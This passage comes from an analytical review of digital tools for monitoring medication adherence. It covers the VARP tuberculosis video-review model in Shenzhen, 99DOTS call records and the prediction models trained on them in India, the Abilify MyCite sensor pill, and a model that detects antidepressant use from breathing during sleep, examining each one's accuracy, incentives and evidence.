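Neither check counts pills. Patients take between two and ten a day, so someone could show eight pills and swallow only two. VARP also can't detect a patient who spits the pills out after the recording ends. Some clinics are stricter. Tan Tock Seng Hospital's *Steps in Video Observed Therapy (VOT)*, from Singapore, describes live video calls in which patients take their pills one at a time and open their mouth for a nurse to check. Guo and colleagues decided against tougher requirements because they feared patients would stop sending videos, a reasonable worry when people have to use the app every day for six months.

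### VARP against the specialists

For the main validation, specialists labelled another 7,237 videos from 992 patients. The table groups them by what the specialists saw.

| What the specialists saw | Videos | Cleared by VARP | Flagged by VARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three actions | 5,653 | 4,982 | 671 |
| Pills placed in the mouth and swallowed, but not shown first | 1,156 | 285 | 871 |
| Pills shown, but not both placed in the mouth and swallowed | 302 | 135 | 167 |
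| Pills not shown, and not both placed in the mouth and swallowed | 126 | 13 | 113 |
| Total | 7,237 | 5,415 | 1,822 |

VARP cleared 4,982 of the 5,653 complete videos and flagged 1,151 of the 1,584 incomplete ones, so its sensitivity was 88.1% and its specificity 72.7%. The community health workers had approved every video, so their sensitivity was 100% and their specificity 0%. Their accuracy was 78.1%, because 78.1% of the videos were complete, compared with 84.7% for VARP.

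VARP cleared 433 incomplete videos, which made up 8% of the videos it cleared. It also flagged 671 complete videos, which made up 37% of those it flagged.

How worrying these errors are depends heavily on what was missing from the video. In nearly three quarters of the incomplete videos, the patient's only omission was not showing the pills before taking them. These patients may well have taken the right medicine, although a viewer could not confirm what it was. Counting these videos and the 671 false alarms together, the specialists saw the patient put the pills in their mouth and swallow in 85% of the videos VARP flagged.

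The third row of the table is more troubling. It covers videos in which patients showed their pills, but the specialists did not see them both put the pills in their mouth and swallow. VARP cleared 45% of these videos, its worst result for any group. A patient who wanted to fake a dose might well produce a video like this, with the pills in plain view and an unconvincing swallow. The pill check should pass such a video, so rejecting it depends on the action check. When the pills were also missing from view, both checks had to fail for a video to be cleared, and VARP cleared only 10%.

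Guo and colleagues present the specificity as evidence that VARP can detect deception, but they did not identify any deceptive patients. Some people with incomplete videos had probably just turned away from the camera.

VARP also did much worse on these videos than in the earlier internal test. The share of incomplete videos that it cleared tripled, from 9% to 27%. Guo and colleagues do not explain the drop. One possible reason is that they had used the internal test to choose between models, which tends to overstate the chosen model's performance. Another is that the videos differed. The published results imply that about half of the internal test videos were incomplete, compared with 22% in the main validation, and what was missing from them may have been more obvious. Real use could be harder still, because both sets left out videos with other people or moving objects in the picture.

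### Why the health workers approved everything

Each health worker in Nanshan had few tuberculosis patients, so the number of videos is an unlikely explanation for the approvals. *A Comprehensive App That Improves Tuberculosis Treatment Management Through Video-Observed Therapy* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study of the same programme, reports a median of two patients per worker and videos of about 10 to 30 seconds. The workers were busy mainly because they also cared for people with 13 other conditions, such as diabetes and mental illness. They typically reviewed a video about 23 hours after the patient sent it and spent 17 seconds on it. That is long enough to play many of the clips, so some workers probably watched a video and approved it anyway.

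Approving videos benefited both patients and health workers. The programme paid patients about 90 yuan (13 dollars) a month for sending in enough videos, and paid health workers extra when their patients had high adherence. A worker who rejected a video had to phone the patient to find out what had happened, and risked lowering the adherence figure that earned the bonus. Guo and colleagues conclude that the workers had come to treat an uploaded video as a confirmed dose.

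Some of the approvals were sensible. A nurse who sees a familiar patient swallow their pills may not care that the patient forgot to hold them up first. But the workers also approved the 428 videos in which specialists did not see the patient both put the pills in their mouth and swallow them. Human review can be stricter. *Feasibility and acceptability pilot of video-based direct observed treatment (vDOT)* (Rodrigues, Varghese and colleagues, 2023) reports that reviewers in Bangalore classed 94% of 2,501 videos as acceptable, so they turned down at least some.

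All this makes the health workers a weak benchmark. Outperforming people who approve everything shows that VARP is better than no review, but not how it compares with a nurse who has time to watch the videos and no bonus at stake. It is also unclear how consistent the specialists were, because they settled disagreements by discussion and the researchers did not keep the original labels.

### Before and after VARP

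Guo and colleagues also compared patients treated before and after the clinic introduced VARP. The first group started between October 2022 and June 2023, and the second between December 2023 and May 2025.

| | Health workers review | VARP reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 149 | 158 |
| Videos received | 22,635 | 18,454 |
| Videos marked "unproved" | 0 | 5,285 (28.6%) |
| Median time until review | 32 hours | 16 seconds |
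| Videos fully dealt with in 24 hours | 58.0% | 80.4% |
| Patients reporting an adverse reaction | 53 (35.6%) | 107 (67.7%) |
| Patients recorded as taking at least 90% of doses | 146 | 150 |
| Patients treated successfully | 142 (95.3%) | 152 (96.2%) |

The clearest improvement is speed, but one video in five still took more than a day to deal with, because a health worker had to log in and, if VARP had flagged the video, phone the patient. Delays matter most for flagged videos, and the study does not report those delays separately. If all the late cases were flagged videos, about two thirds of flags went unresolved for more than a day.

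Whether VARP saved staff time is less certain. At the old pace of 17 seconds a video, watching all 18,454 videos would have taken about 85 hours. VARP instead generated 5,285 flags, or about 33 per patient, and each was supposed to lead to a phone call. If a call and its paperwork took longer than about a minute, the health workers spent more time than before. Guo and colleagues did not measure how long the calls took and drew no conclusion about the total workload.

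Still, the calls may have been worthwhile. The share of patients who reported an adverse reaction almost doubled. The drugs had not changed, so the most likely reason is that health workers were talking to patients more often. In the programme's 2020 study, only 25.5% of VOT patients had reported a reaction, even though the app asked them about it every day. The English trial also recorded more reactions with VOT than with DOT, and its staff had told patients to mention any problems on video. *Characterizing Tuberculosis Medication Side Effects Using Video Directly Observed Therapy Monitoring* (Sekandi, Bwambale and colleagues, 2026) has since used reports from the Kampala trial to study side effects in more detail.

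Catching side effects early is valuable because they are a common reason for changing or stopping treatment. But patients get a phone call whether VARP's flag is correct or a false alarm, so this benefit may depend little on its accuracy. A clinic could test this by phoning some patients at random and checking whether they report as many reactions as flagged patients do.

Adherence and treatment success did not differ significantly. Success rates were already above 95%, which left little room for improvement, and a study of about 300 people could not have detected a small improvement.

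The programme stopped its monthly payments to patients during the VARP period, which further complicates the comparison. Losing the payments may have made patients less willing to send videos and hidden a benefit from VARP, but it also removed a reason to fake videos. Guo and colleagues report no significant difference in the proportion of expected videos that patients uploaded, but they do not explain why the totals average 152 videos per patient before VARP and 117 after.

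The earlier period also included the winter when China abandoned its zero-COVID policy and infections surged, which may have slowed the health workers down. Because the clinic did not assign patients to the two systems at random, VARP's effect is hard to separate from other changes between the periods.

### Deleted videos

Once VARP clears a video, the system keeps the result and deletes the recording. It deletes flagged videos too, after a health worker has phoned the patient and recorded the outcome.

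This improves patients' privacy. The videos show patients' faces and reveal that they have a stigmatised disease. In the 2020 study, 43% of VOT patients felt that recording and uploading videos violated their privacy at least occasionally. Guo and colleagues say patients had become increasingly unwilling to have their recordings stored for long periods.

However, deletion also makes VARP's most serious mistakes almost impossible to find. VARP cleared 13,169 videos in the before-and-after study, and if its error rate was the same as in the validation, about 1,050 of them were incomplete. No health worker had to look at those videos, and nobody can review them now. If a patient in one of those videos relapses or develops drug resistance, the doctor will see only a series of "proved" doses. Concern about automation bias usually centres on people who accept a machine's verdict too readily, but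 here even a sceptical doctor would have no video to check.

The clinic discovered the health workers' blanket approvals only because it had kept the videos. Under the current rules, a similar failure in VARP could go unnoticed. The share of wrongly cleared videos could rise if, for example, patients got new phones or the manufacturer changed the colour of a capsule. The clinic has hired VARP's developer to retrain it on videos it misjudged, but the system routinely deletes the ones it wrongly cleared.

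It is also unclear where the validation videos came from. Guo and colleagues describe them as post-deployment, but the set includes 5,415 videos that VARP cleared, which the deployed system would have deleted. If the videos came from the older archive, the results may not apply as well to current patients.

One possible compromise is for the clinic to keep a small random sample of cleared videos for a few weeks, with patients' consent, so that a specialist can check them before deletion. A 2% sample would have been about 260 videos over the study's 18 months. That would be enough to notice if the error rate had doubled, and the clinic would still delete almost all recordings immediately.

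### The patient has the last word

When VARP flags a video, the health worker phones to ask whether the patient took the medicine, and the answer becomes the final record. A patient who faked the dose can still say they took it. VARP's specificity of 72.7% therefore applies to its initial classification, and the final record may be considerably less reliable.

The published figures show that the record depends heavily on these conversations. Of the 158 patients in the VARP group, 140 uploaded fewer than 90% of their expected videos, yet 150 were recorded as taking at least 90% of their doses. At least 132 patients must therefore have reached that level partly through doses they reported by phone. The same was true of at least 122 of the 149 patients in the earlier group. Comparing adherence between the groups therefore largely means comparing what patients told health workers.

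Self-report can be badly wrong, as the VOICE trial of HIV-prevention drugs showed. Guo and colleagues accept that some deception will go undetected, but suggest that direct questions make it harder to sustain. That is plausible, especially if the same health worker calls every time. As with AiCure's app, the record would be more useful if it separated doses seen on video from doses reported by phone.

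### Patients and pills outside the test

VARP was trained to recognise the tablets and capsules that Nanshan's patients use. For the first two months they take red tablets that combine four drugs, and for the next four months black and orange capsules that combine two. Patients in Nanshan who need separate pills or unusual doses have to use DOT instead of VOT. Clinics elsewhere would need to retrain VARP on pictures of their own medicines, and Guo and colleagues expect it to perform much worse without that. *Overcoming structural barriers to tuberculosis treatment in Africa through digital technologies* (Manyazewal, Kempker and colleagues, 2026) describes other obstacles in African countries, which have struggled to bring digital adherence tools into routine care even after successful trials because of funding problems, power cuts and the cost of phones and data.

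The before-and-after study also excluded people with unsuitable phones or unreliable internet connections, and people who needed a carer's help with VOT, including some with intellectual disabilities, mental illness, hearing or speech problems, or severe illness. Many of these patients are at higher risk of missing doses. A carer who hands over the pills would appear in the video, and the developers had removed such videos from training and testing, so VARP's accuracy on them is unknown. The English trial, which deliberately recruited people with difficult lives, suggests that many such patients can manage VOT when staff provide a phone and personal support.

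Finally, the specialists judged only the videos, and no one tested whether the drugs had reached the patients' bodies. Nanshan could readily check this, because its patients already give blood and urine samples every two weeks for the first two months and monthly after that. Testing some of the urine for isoniazid or rifampicin would show how often patients with cleared videos had no sign of the drug, at least around the time of their clinic visits.

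## Phone calls as evidence of doses, and predictions built on them: 99DOTS in India

99DOTS, which India introduced nationally in 2015, lets patients take their tuberculosis pills at home and report each dose with a free call from any phone. Video review requires a smartphone and mobile data, which many people with tuberculosis don't have. More than 500,000 patients had registered with 99DOTS by 2018, as Muniyandi, Salam and Nagarajan (2026) report in *Patient-centered and technology-enabled strategies to improve tuberculosis treatment adherence*. Health workers use the call records to decide whom to contact, and researchers have used them to train models that predict who will miss doses.

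### How a call becomes a dose

The pills come in a blister pack inside a paper sleeve. Pushing out a dose reveals a phone number that the patient could not have predicted, so a call to that number shows that the patient has opened that day's dose, but not that they swallowed it. The system logs the dose only if the call comes from a phone registered to that patient.

*Learning to Prescribe Interventions for Tuberculosis Patients Using Digital Adherence Data* (Killian, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes the follow-up in Mumbai when a patient doesn't call. The patient and their health worker get a text message by the afternoon. If the patient still doesn't call, the worker phones them, and may visit after several days without a call. Workers can also enter doses by hand, for instance after a network failure. They entered about a third of the 2.17 million doses recorded in Mumbai between February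 2017 and September 2018.

Some newer versions are simpler but give weaker evidence. In Ethiopia, according to *Facilitators and barriers to uptake of digital adherence technologies*, patients texted a code that stayed valid for a week. They could therefore send it without opening that day's dose.

### Calls compared with urine tests

The most informative accuracy study in Zary and colleagues' 2024 review took place in India. Researchers gave 608 patients an unannounced urine test for isoniazid and checked how many doses each had reported by phone over three days, including the day of the test.

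| | Drug in urine | No drug in urine |
|---|---|---|
| **Reported two or three doses** | 330 | 20 |
| **Reported one dose or none** | 211 | 47 |

Sensitivity was 61% and specificity 70%. The calls classed 258 people as non-adherent, and 211 of them (82%) had the drug in their urine.

Part of this mismatch comes from the definitions. Someone who took and reported only one of the three doses would count as non-adherent by phone but could still pass the urine test. A second analysis of the same patients defined non-adherence more strictly, as no reported dose in 72 hours, but 157 of the 201 people flagged (78%) still had the drug in their urine. Similarly, 41 of the 52 flags in a Tanzanian study of 197 people were false alarms.

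The Indian researchers also tested the effect of having health workers phone patients who had not called in and add the doses those patients reported. The number of people flagged fell from 258 to 81, and sensitivity rose to 89%, but specificity dropped to 33%. Of the 47 people who had been correctly flagged before the doses were added, 25 now counted as adherent. As in Shenzhen, talking to patients removed many false alarms but also many correct ones.

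### Why patients who take their pills don't call

Besides poor signal and shared phones, Zary and colleagues list inadequate training as a reason for under-reporting. Some patients tire of calling every day for six months. Muniyandi and colleagues add stigma and unfamiliarity with mobile phones, and say that health workers have accepted 99DOTS more readily than patients have.

In Mumbai, nearly 15% of patients with a recorded treatment outcome called on fewer than a quarter of days but were cured or completed treatment. They may have missed some doses, but they are unlikely to have missed three quarters of them. Other patients called in batches. Killian and colleagues describe one who missed two days of calls and then made three in one day, apparently to catch up.

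Over-reporting can happen when a patient calls to hide a missed dose or a health worker adds doses to improve the clinic's figures. These errors are less common than under-reporting in the Indian study, but they may be more harmful because nobody follows them up.

### How digital pillboxes compare

Patients with a digital pillbox don't need to call. In a Chinese study of 319 patients, the box's record and the result of a urine test for rifampicin differed for only six people. That is far better than any result for 99DOTS, although Zary and colleagues note that no other study in their review used this method to test for rifampicin.

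Results elsewhere vary widely, even with the same kind of box. In a trial of once-weekly treatment for latent tuberculosis infection, the boxes correctly identified 96% of adherent participants in the United States but only 54% in South Africa. The trial checked the boxes against pill counts, so anyone who threw pills away would look adherent on both measures.

The evidence mildly favours pillboxes over calls, but pillboxes cost more. In their 2018 review, Subbaraman and colleagues put 99DOTS at $5 to $6 per patient for a full course of treatment, about half of it for the sleeves. Pillboxes cost between $14 and $130 each.

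### The case for a cheap, imperfect signal

India had an estimated 2.7 million cases of tuberculosis in 2017, and a single health worker in Mumbai may look after more than 100 patients. Many clinics cannot watch patients take every dose, and doing so may not be worthwhile. Subbaraman and colleagues cite systematic reviews in which directly observed therapy (DOT) did no better than letting patients take their pills unsupervised, on measures including cure and relapse. Patients can also lose income or even their jobs because of daily trips to a clinic.

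Without 99DOTS, a programme in this position might realistically know almost nothing about patients between appointments. The urine tests show that the calls provide some information. Among the 608 patients, 18% of those flagged had no drug in their urine, compared with 6% of those not flagged. If health workers had phoned 258 patients at random, they would have reached about 28 of the 67 people without the drug. They would have reached 47 by phoning the 258 flagged patients.

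This supports using missed calls to decide whom to phone, since a mistaken phone call does little harm. It gives less support for sending a health worker across the city, and less still for moving someone to daily DOT, because each step costs more and about four in five flagged patients had taken their medicine recently. Zary and colleagues also warn that too many false alarms may lead health workers to ignore the data altogether.

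### Trials of treatment outcomes

The ASCENT project (Adherence Support Coalition to End TB) tested pillboxes and medication labels in Ethiopia, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania and Ukraine between 2021 and 2023. Researchers randomly assigned health facilities, or districts in Ukraine, to usual care or to one of these tools combined with extra support for patients who appeared to be missing doses. *Rates and Risk Factors for On‐Treatment Mortality Among a Cohort of Adults*, published in October 2025, reports that treatment outcomes did not improve in any of the five countries.

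The Ethiopian trial followed 3,858 patients for a year from the start of treatment, long enough to detect some relapses. Poor outcomes occurred in 7.3% of patients with usual care, 7.4% with a pillbox and 7.7% with labels. The confidence intervals are compatible with a reduction of one or two percentage points, which would matter in a country with many cases, but they make a large benefit unlikely.

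*Process Evaluation of Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Trials of Digital Adherence Technologies* (2025) partly attributes the tools' lack of benefit to how clinics carried out the programme and how many patients it reached. Most patients in Ethiopia also did well without the tools. Inaccurate signals could have contributed by sending health workers to the wrong people, but the outcome results alone can't show how much.

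Muniyandi and colleagues are more optimistic, and cite a meta-analysis in which pillboxes greatly improved adherence compared with DOT. Both findings could be true if patients take somewhat more of their pills, but too few avoid relapse or death as a result for a trial to detect the difference.

An Indian trial should give more direct evidence on daily calls. ISRCTN's *A trial comparing digital tools to help tuberculosis patients complete their treatment* (2026) describes 1,081 patients randomly assigned to daily calls, a smart pillbox or a single call each time they refill their prescription. If the expected signal doesn't arrive, patients in all three groups get a phone call and then a home visit. The trial tests whether a daily signal is better than a monthly one, and up to three urine tests at random times will measure adherence separately.

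The registry entry dates from August 2026 and has no results. With about 360 people in each group, the trial could probably detect a halving of poor outcomes but not a much smaller benefit. The researchers registered the trial five months after enrolling the last patient, which makes it harder to confirm that they chose their outcome measures in advance.

### Predicting the next week's calls

Killian and colleagues, who had data on nearly 17,000 Mumbai patients from 252 health centres, applied machine learning to the call records. Their main model used a week of a patient's calls, along with details such as age band, sex and treatment centre, to predict whether the patient would soon miss enough calls to need attention.

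The 99DOTS dashboard already set each patient's attention level by counting missed calls over seven days. Four or more moved the patient to "high", none or one moved the patient to "medium", and two or three left the level unchanged. The researchers wanted to identify patients who were about to move from medium to high, so that a health worker could step in earlier.

Health workers had already been intervening, usually without recording it. Suppose a patient misses a week of calls, gets a home visit and then calls every day for the next week. The records show only a bad week followed by a good one. A model trained on many such cases would predict that patients recover after a bad week without a visit. A clinic that relied on this prediction would stop visiting the people whom visits had helped.

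Killian and colleagues had no record of home visits, so they inferred when visits were likely. Health workers in Mumbai told them that patients who were missing doses got priority, so the researchers assumed that only patients at high attention received visits. They then trained the model only on patients at medium attention, to predict whether each would reach high attention within seven days. Under that assumption, patients who reached high attention did so before any visit could take place, and the others should have had no visit that week.

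This is a neat solution, but it depends on an assumption that nobody could check against visit records. It also doesn't remove the effect of earlier visits. A patient visited two weeks ago might be back at medium and still calling because of that visit. The method covers only home visits, since health workers could text or phone almost anyone.

On past data, the model found 248 patients who were about to reach high-attention status, while a simple count of missed calls found 204 with the same rate of false alarms. The model also gave earlier warning, so health workers would have had a chance to act before 360 missed doses, compared with 204 with the count. These missed doses were inferred from missing calls.

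The researchers then simulated a health worker who had 100 patients and could visit one area of the city each day for a week. The aim was to reach as many patients as possible by the first day they would otherwise have missed a dose. One version of the model was trained to predict missed doses accurately, and a separate program used its predictions to plan the visits. The other version was trained on how well the plans based on its predictions worked. Its plans led to about 15% more successful visits, though its predictions were less accurate overall.

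The worker can reach only seven areas in a week, so the predictions need to be accurate about the few areas where many patients need help. Mistakes about areas that would never make the list don't affect the worker's visits. A visit counted as successful if the worker arrived in time, whether or not it would have changed what the patient did. The model was not in use when the paper came out. Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020) describe the same project in *AI for Social Impact* and say that only a field test can confirm that such a system achieves its goal.

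### How a model can learn who calls

Even after correcting for hidden visits, there is a larger problem with what the model predicts, as there is with AiCure's forecasts. In a hypothetical example, a city has two clinics with 500 patients each, one in an area with good phone coverage and the other in an area with poor coverage. At each clinic, 50 patients are missing their doses.

| | Good coverage | Poor coverage |
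|---|---|---|
| Missing doses, not calling | 30 | 40 |
| Missing doses, still calling | 20 | 10 |
| Taking doses, not calling | 45 | 225 |
| Taking doses and calling | 405 | 225 |
| **Recorded as missing doses** | **75 (15%)** | **265 (53%)** |

A model trained on these records then ranks new patients who haven't started calling yet. Apart from their clinic, the patients look much the same, so the model puts everyone from the area with poor coverage at the top. If the city can afford 100 home visits, all of the visits go to that area.

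Of the 100 patients chosen, only about 10 will be missing doses, the same number that random visits would have found. The choice looks better in the call records, because about 53 of the 100 will fail to call, compared with 34 if the city had chosen at random. If the city used to divide its visits equally, the clinic with good coverage loses 50 visits, and about five patients there who needed help no longer get it. Patients who miss doses but keep calling are the worst off, because more call data will only make them look more reliable.

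The Mumbai model was less crude. It used each patient's recent calls and excluded patients already at high attention, who would include most of those who never call. Health workers following the dashboard would still visit these excluded patients. The model also used treatment centre as an input, and Killian and colleagues found that patients who did well without calling were concentrated at certain centres. Urine tests on a sample of patients would have shown how much the model was predicting missed doses rather than phone habits.

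The researchers looked for patients who took their pills without calling. One of the best clues was that a health worker had already entered doses for them by hand in the first week. Counting those entries identified these patients almost as well as machine learning did. The researchers suggested moving them to another form of monitoring, which seems more useful than repeatedly checking why they haven't called.

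### Prediction across India

India has since deployed prediction widely, using a different approach. Kulkarni, Golechha and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Treatment Adherence of Tuberculosis Patients at Scale*, call 99DOTS data an approximate measure of adherence. The team, mostly from the non-profit institute Wadhwani AI, instead used national treatment records for nearly 700,000 patients in four states to predict loss to follow-up, meaning a break in treatment of at least 30 days in a row.

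This is a much better label than a missed call, but it captures only the most extreme non-adherence. It can also hide the effect of past help, since a patient who stayed in treatment because of home visits gets the same label as one who was never at risk.

When the researchers tested the model on later patients, the 20% with the highest risk scores included 62% of those who were later lost. Only 9% of this high-risk group were lost, because loss was rare overall, at 2.8% of all patients. The model is still clearly better than random selection for deciding who gets extra support. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend keeping standard care for everyone and adding to it for high-risk patients, which limits the harm from a wrong score if staff have time for the extra work. The model performed much worse in some districts and somewhat worse for women.

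The most useful piece of information was whether a patient's bank details were on file. Kulkarni and colleagues see this as a sign that the patient receives monthly government payments, which encourage people to continue treatment. Staff may also have been more likely to enter the details of patients who stayed in treatment. In that case, having bank details on file would partly be a result of staying, and would be less useful for predicting at the start who will stay.

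In April 2023, BioSpectrum India's *Wadhwani Institute deploys AI solution for TB treatment at govt health facilities* reported that a related tool, which predicts deaths as well as loss to follow-up, had launched in the state of Haryana. Wadhwani AI says on its website that the tool, now called PATO, had covered more than 267,000 patients by July 2025. The same page has an earlier count of nearly 35,000 high-risk patients and just over 22,000 targeted interventions, so roughly a third or more of the high-risk patients apparently received no targeted follow-up.

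The claims about its effect are hard to assess because none of the sources describes a comparison group. Wadhwani AI reports 20% fewer adverse outcomes among patients who received follow-up. India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare (2025) reported a 27% decline after deployment, and the Press Information Bureau's *Transforming Healthcare Delivery Through Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats that figure and describes the deployment as nationwide. Patients whom health workers manage to reach may be more likely to finish treatment anyway, and outcomes may have been improving for other reasons, such as health services recovering after the pandemic. Randomly choosing which of India's 780 districts got the tool first would have provided a fair comparison.

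## Signals from the body: the Abilify MyCite pill and a model that reads sleep

Two methods check adherence using signals from the body, whereas a call to 99DOTS shows that someone opened a blister pack and a treatment video shows a pill going into a mouth. Abilify MyCite is an antipsychotic tablet with a sensor that signals from the stomach. A research model published in October 2025 uses a night's breathing to infer whether a person takes an antidepressant. Both are for people with mental illness, some of whom have strong reasons to stop their medicine and may object to being watched.

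### How the MyCite system works

Otsuka, a Japanese drug company, developed MyCite with Proteus Digital Health, an American maker of ingestible sensors. The tablet contains aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. The European Medicines Agency's *Withdrawal Assessment report* (2020) describes how the system works. A sensor the size of a grain of sand switches on in the stomach and sends a code identifying the tablet and its dose. A patch on the patient's torso picks up the code and records the time, along with heart rate, steps and body position. The patch sends these data to a phone app, and doctors or relatives can see them on a website if the patient agrees.

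The system registers a dose only if the sensor signals for at least 49 seconds, the patch is on the skin and close enough to detect the signal, and the phone is paired with the patch. If any of these fails, a dose the patient took looks like a missed one. The opposite error, recording a dose the patient didn't swallow, is less likely because the patch needs a code from a dissolving tablet. Otsuka also satisfied the European assessors that it could prevent patients from triggering the patch by dissolving a tablet next to it.

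In the version planned for Europe, the app would send a notification if it had not detected a dose two hours after it was due. The patient could reply "I took the medication", and the doctor would see the answer. As with AiCure's app, the record would combine doses the system detected with doses the patient reported.

### What the US label says

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declined to approve MyCite in April 2016 but approved it on 13 November 2017, according to Citeline's *FDA Approves First Digital Pill*. The December 2020 version of the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* describes the sensor as "intended to track drug ingestion" and says nobody has established whether MyCite improves adherence or helps doctors adjust the dose.

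The label advises against using MyCite to track doses in real time or in an emergency. The app detects most tablets within 30 minutes, but detection can take two hours or fail altogether. Patients whose tablet doesn't register should not take another.

That last instruction addresses a real danger. In one of Otsuka's trials, 6 of 67 patients took an overdose, though the European report does not establish that a missing signal led them to do so. In another trial, 51 of patients' 136 calls to a support centre were about the part of the app that shows whether a pill has registered.

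The Carlat Report's *Abilify MyCite*, an article in a newsletter for psychiatrists, criticised Otsuka for presenting no data showing that the product improves adherence. The FDA's decision to approve it is still defensible, since aripiprazole was already an approved drug and the label states plainly what the sensor adds. But the approval gives a doctor little reason to choose MyCite over ordinary aripiprazole.

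### How often the sensor registers a dose

The European report includes accuracy figures from Proteus's own studies and from two eight-week trials of MyCite in the United States. The detection rate falls sharply once patients go home.

| Setting | Doses registered |
|---|---|
| Proteus studies, compared with direct observation | 97.3% |
| Newer sensor, with staff watching | 388 of 392 (99.0%) |
| First MyCite trial, placebo tablets with sensors, under supervision | 93.2% |
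| First MyCite trial, daily aripiprazole tablets | 1,824 of 3,072 expected (59.4%) |

Proteus also quotes a 99.7% detection rate for the newer sensor. That figure excludes 24 doses taken by three people whose patches appeared to have poor skin contact. The system missed three of those 24 doses, compared with one of the other 368. A patient whose patch fits badly could therefore have many false gaps in their record even if the average detection rate is high.

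Otsuka suggested the 93.2% might include tablets that patients had not swallowed despite supervision. That is possible, but it would mean the trial staff had not supervised properly. The 59.4% is even harder to interpret, because it combines doses the system failed to detect with doses patients skipped.

The second trial, which enrolled 49 people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or depression, helps to separate the two. According to trial records of how much medicine they used, 92% took more than 90% of their doses, but the digital record put that figure at only 16%.

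Records of medicine used can overstate adherence, as pill counts did in the VOICE trial, so true adherence may lie in between. But these patients wore the patch only 78% of the time on average. The system recorded a tablet on 71% of all days, and Otsuka pointed out that this rose to 89% when counting only days with good patch coverage. The European Medicines Agency replied that the other days could not simply be ignored. A doctor reading the record also has to decide what those gaps mean.

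### What the failure rate means over a month

If a patient takes a tablet every day for 30 days and the system detects 97.3% of doses, the chance that it detects all 30 is 0.973 to the power of 30, or 44%. The chance of at least one false gap is therefore 56%.

| Detection rate | Average false gaps in 30 doses | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 99.0% | 0.3 | 26% |
| 97.3% | 0.8 | 56% |
| 93.2% | 2.0 | 88% |

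These figures are based on the assumption that each dose has the same chance of failing to register. If failures cluster in patients with badly fitting patches, fewer patients will have false gaps, but those who do will have more of them. Either way, a single gap is weak evidence that a patient missed a dose.

In a clinic where patients skip some doses, more of the gaps in the record would be doses they actually missed. If 100 patients swallowed 85% of their tablets, roughly the average in Vrijens's electronic monitoring data, they would miss 450 of 3,000 doses in a month. With 97.3% detection, the system would also fail to register 69 doses that they took. About 87% of the gaps would therefore be missed doses, far better than the roughly 18% for phone calls in India.

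But this assumes that patients always wear the patch. If they wore it only 78% of the time, as in the second trial, and the system recorded no doses taken without it, false gaps would rise from 69 to about 617, and only 42% of gaps would be real. Getting patients to wear the patch would improve the record's accuracy more than improving the sensor would.

### The European objections

The European assessors also questioned how Otsuka tested the sensors before sale. Proteus had developed an activation test that measures how long a sensor signals. Its results varied widely, and some sensors did not signal at all. The assessors considered the test method poorly justified and inadequately validated. They rejected Otsuka's criteria for passing the sensors and asked for a limit on defects "as low as reasonably possible".

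The same report describes the failure rate in storage tests as very low by Otsuka's criteria, with no increase over time. The public version does not give the defect rate that Otsuka proposed to accept, so doctors cannot work out how many false gaps defective sensors would cause. If 1% of sensors did not work, a patient taking one tablet a day would have an extra false gap about every three months, even if the patch and phone worked perfectly. The assessors would not agree a shelf life for the tablets until Otsuka resolved the problems with the test.

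The clinical evidence had more basic problems. Neither trial had a comparison group or was designed to test how accurately MyCite measures adherence or whether it helps patients. The first mainly tested whether patients could apply the patch and pair it with the phone. After three weeks of training and five weeks of home use, 37 of 67 had managed this unaided on at least one visit. The second mainly counted calls to and from the support centre.

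About a third of patients in each trial had skin reactions to the patch, such as rashes or itching. In Europe, Otsuka planned to sell a new two-part patch with different glue, but it had not used this patch in any of the clinical trials. The European Medicines Agency concluded that the product's therapeutic benefit was highly uncertain, that Otsuka had not studied its safety well enough, and that its benefits did not outweigh its risks. Otsuka withdrew its application in July 2020.

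The assessors wanted a detection accuracy of nearly 100%, which few methods of measuring adherence achieve. The agency had earlier accepted Proteus's sensor for measuring adherence in clinical trials. The two positions are compatible because a few undetected doses barely change a trial's average, but in ordinary care a single undetected dose could lead a patient to take a second tablet.

MyCite seems to be off the market in the United States as well. TheraRadar's *ABILIFY MYCITE KIT*, a drug database entry with data from March 2026, lists it as discontinued but gives no reason. Otsuka was still issuing new terms of use for the system in May 2024.

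### Inferring antidepressants from a night's breathing

A patient who won't wear a patch might accept a sensor across the room. In *Transformer Model Detects Antidepressant Use from a Single Night of Sleep*, Mirzazadeh, Cadavid and colleagues (2025) trained a model to detect the effects of antidepressants on sleep. Many of these drugs delay and shorten REM sleep, the stage in which most vivid dreams occur, and breathing differs from one sleep stage to another.

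The researchers combined six datasets with 62,606 nights from about 20,000 people, of whom 1,842 reported taking an antidepressant. Five datasets came from sleep studies in which people wore a breathing belt or a tube under the nose. The sixth, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used a radio sensor that tracks chest movements without touching the sleeper. Only 145 people took part in the MIT study, but they contributed 60% of all the nights.

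The model first learned to reconstruct brain-wave recordings from breathing recorded on the same night. The researchers then kept that part of the model unchanged and trained a second part to distinguish nights with and without antidepressants. The trained model needs only the breathing signal to produce a score between 0 and 1.

The researchers tested the model only on people it had not trained on. They also kept one dataset, the Wisconsin Sleep Cohort of 1,122 people, entirely out of training. The average AUC was 0.84 across the six datasets and 0.87 for Wisconsin, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. Simpler models that used standard sleep measurements averaged 0.75 to 0.77 on the datasets where the researchers could run them.

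The Wisconsin result suggests that the model works in a study it was not trained on, but the participants were 95% white and had an average age of 59. Across all the data, only 1.4% of antidepressant users were in their twenties, and the AUC for that age group was 0.74.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the drug. The table gives results with the cut-off set so that the model correctly classified 83% of non-users.

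| Antidepressant | AUC | Users identified |
|---|---|---|
| SNRIs, such as venlafaxine | 0.96 | 94% |
| SSRIs, such as sertraline | 0.90–0.93 | 77–88% |
| Tricyclics, an older group | 0.76–0.81 | 56% |
| Mirtazapine | 0.72 | 43% |
| Bupropion | 0.61 | 33% |

The title's claim about a single night also needs some qualification, because the researchers averaged each person's scores across nights before calculating the AUC. Most people in the sleep studies had one or two nights of data, but those in the MIT group had an average of about 260. The MIT group's AUC of 0.88 is therefore weak evidence of what one night can show.

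### What the sleep model cannot tell a doctor

The model learned to distinguish people who said they took an antidepressant from people who did not. Monitoring adherence is a different task, because a doctor needs to know which patients have stopped taking their prescription. The researchers had no drug levels or observed doses to test whether the model could do this, and they assumed that everyone who reported an antidepressant was taking it as prescribed.

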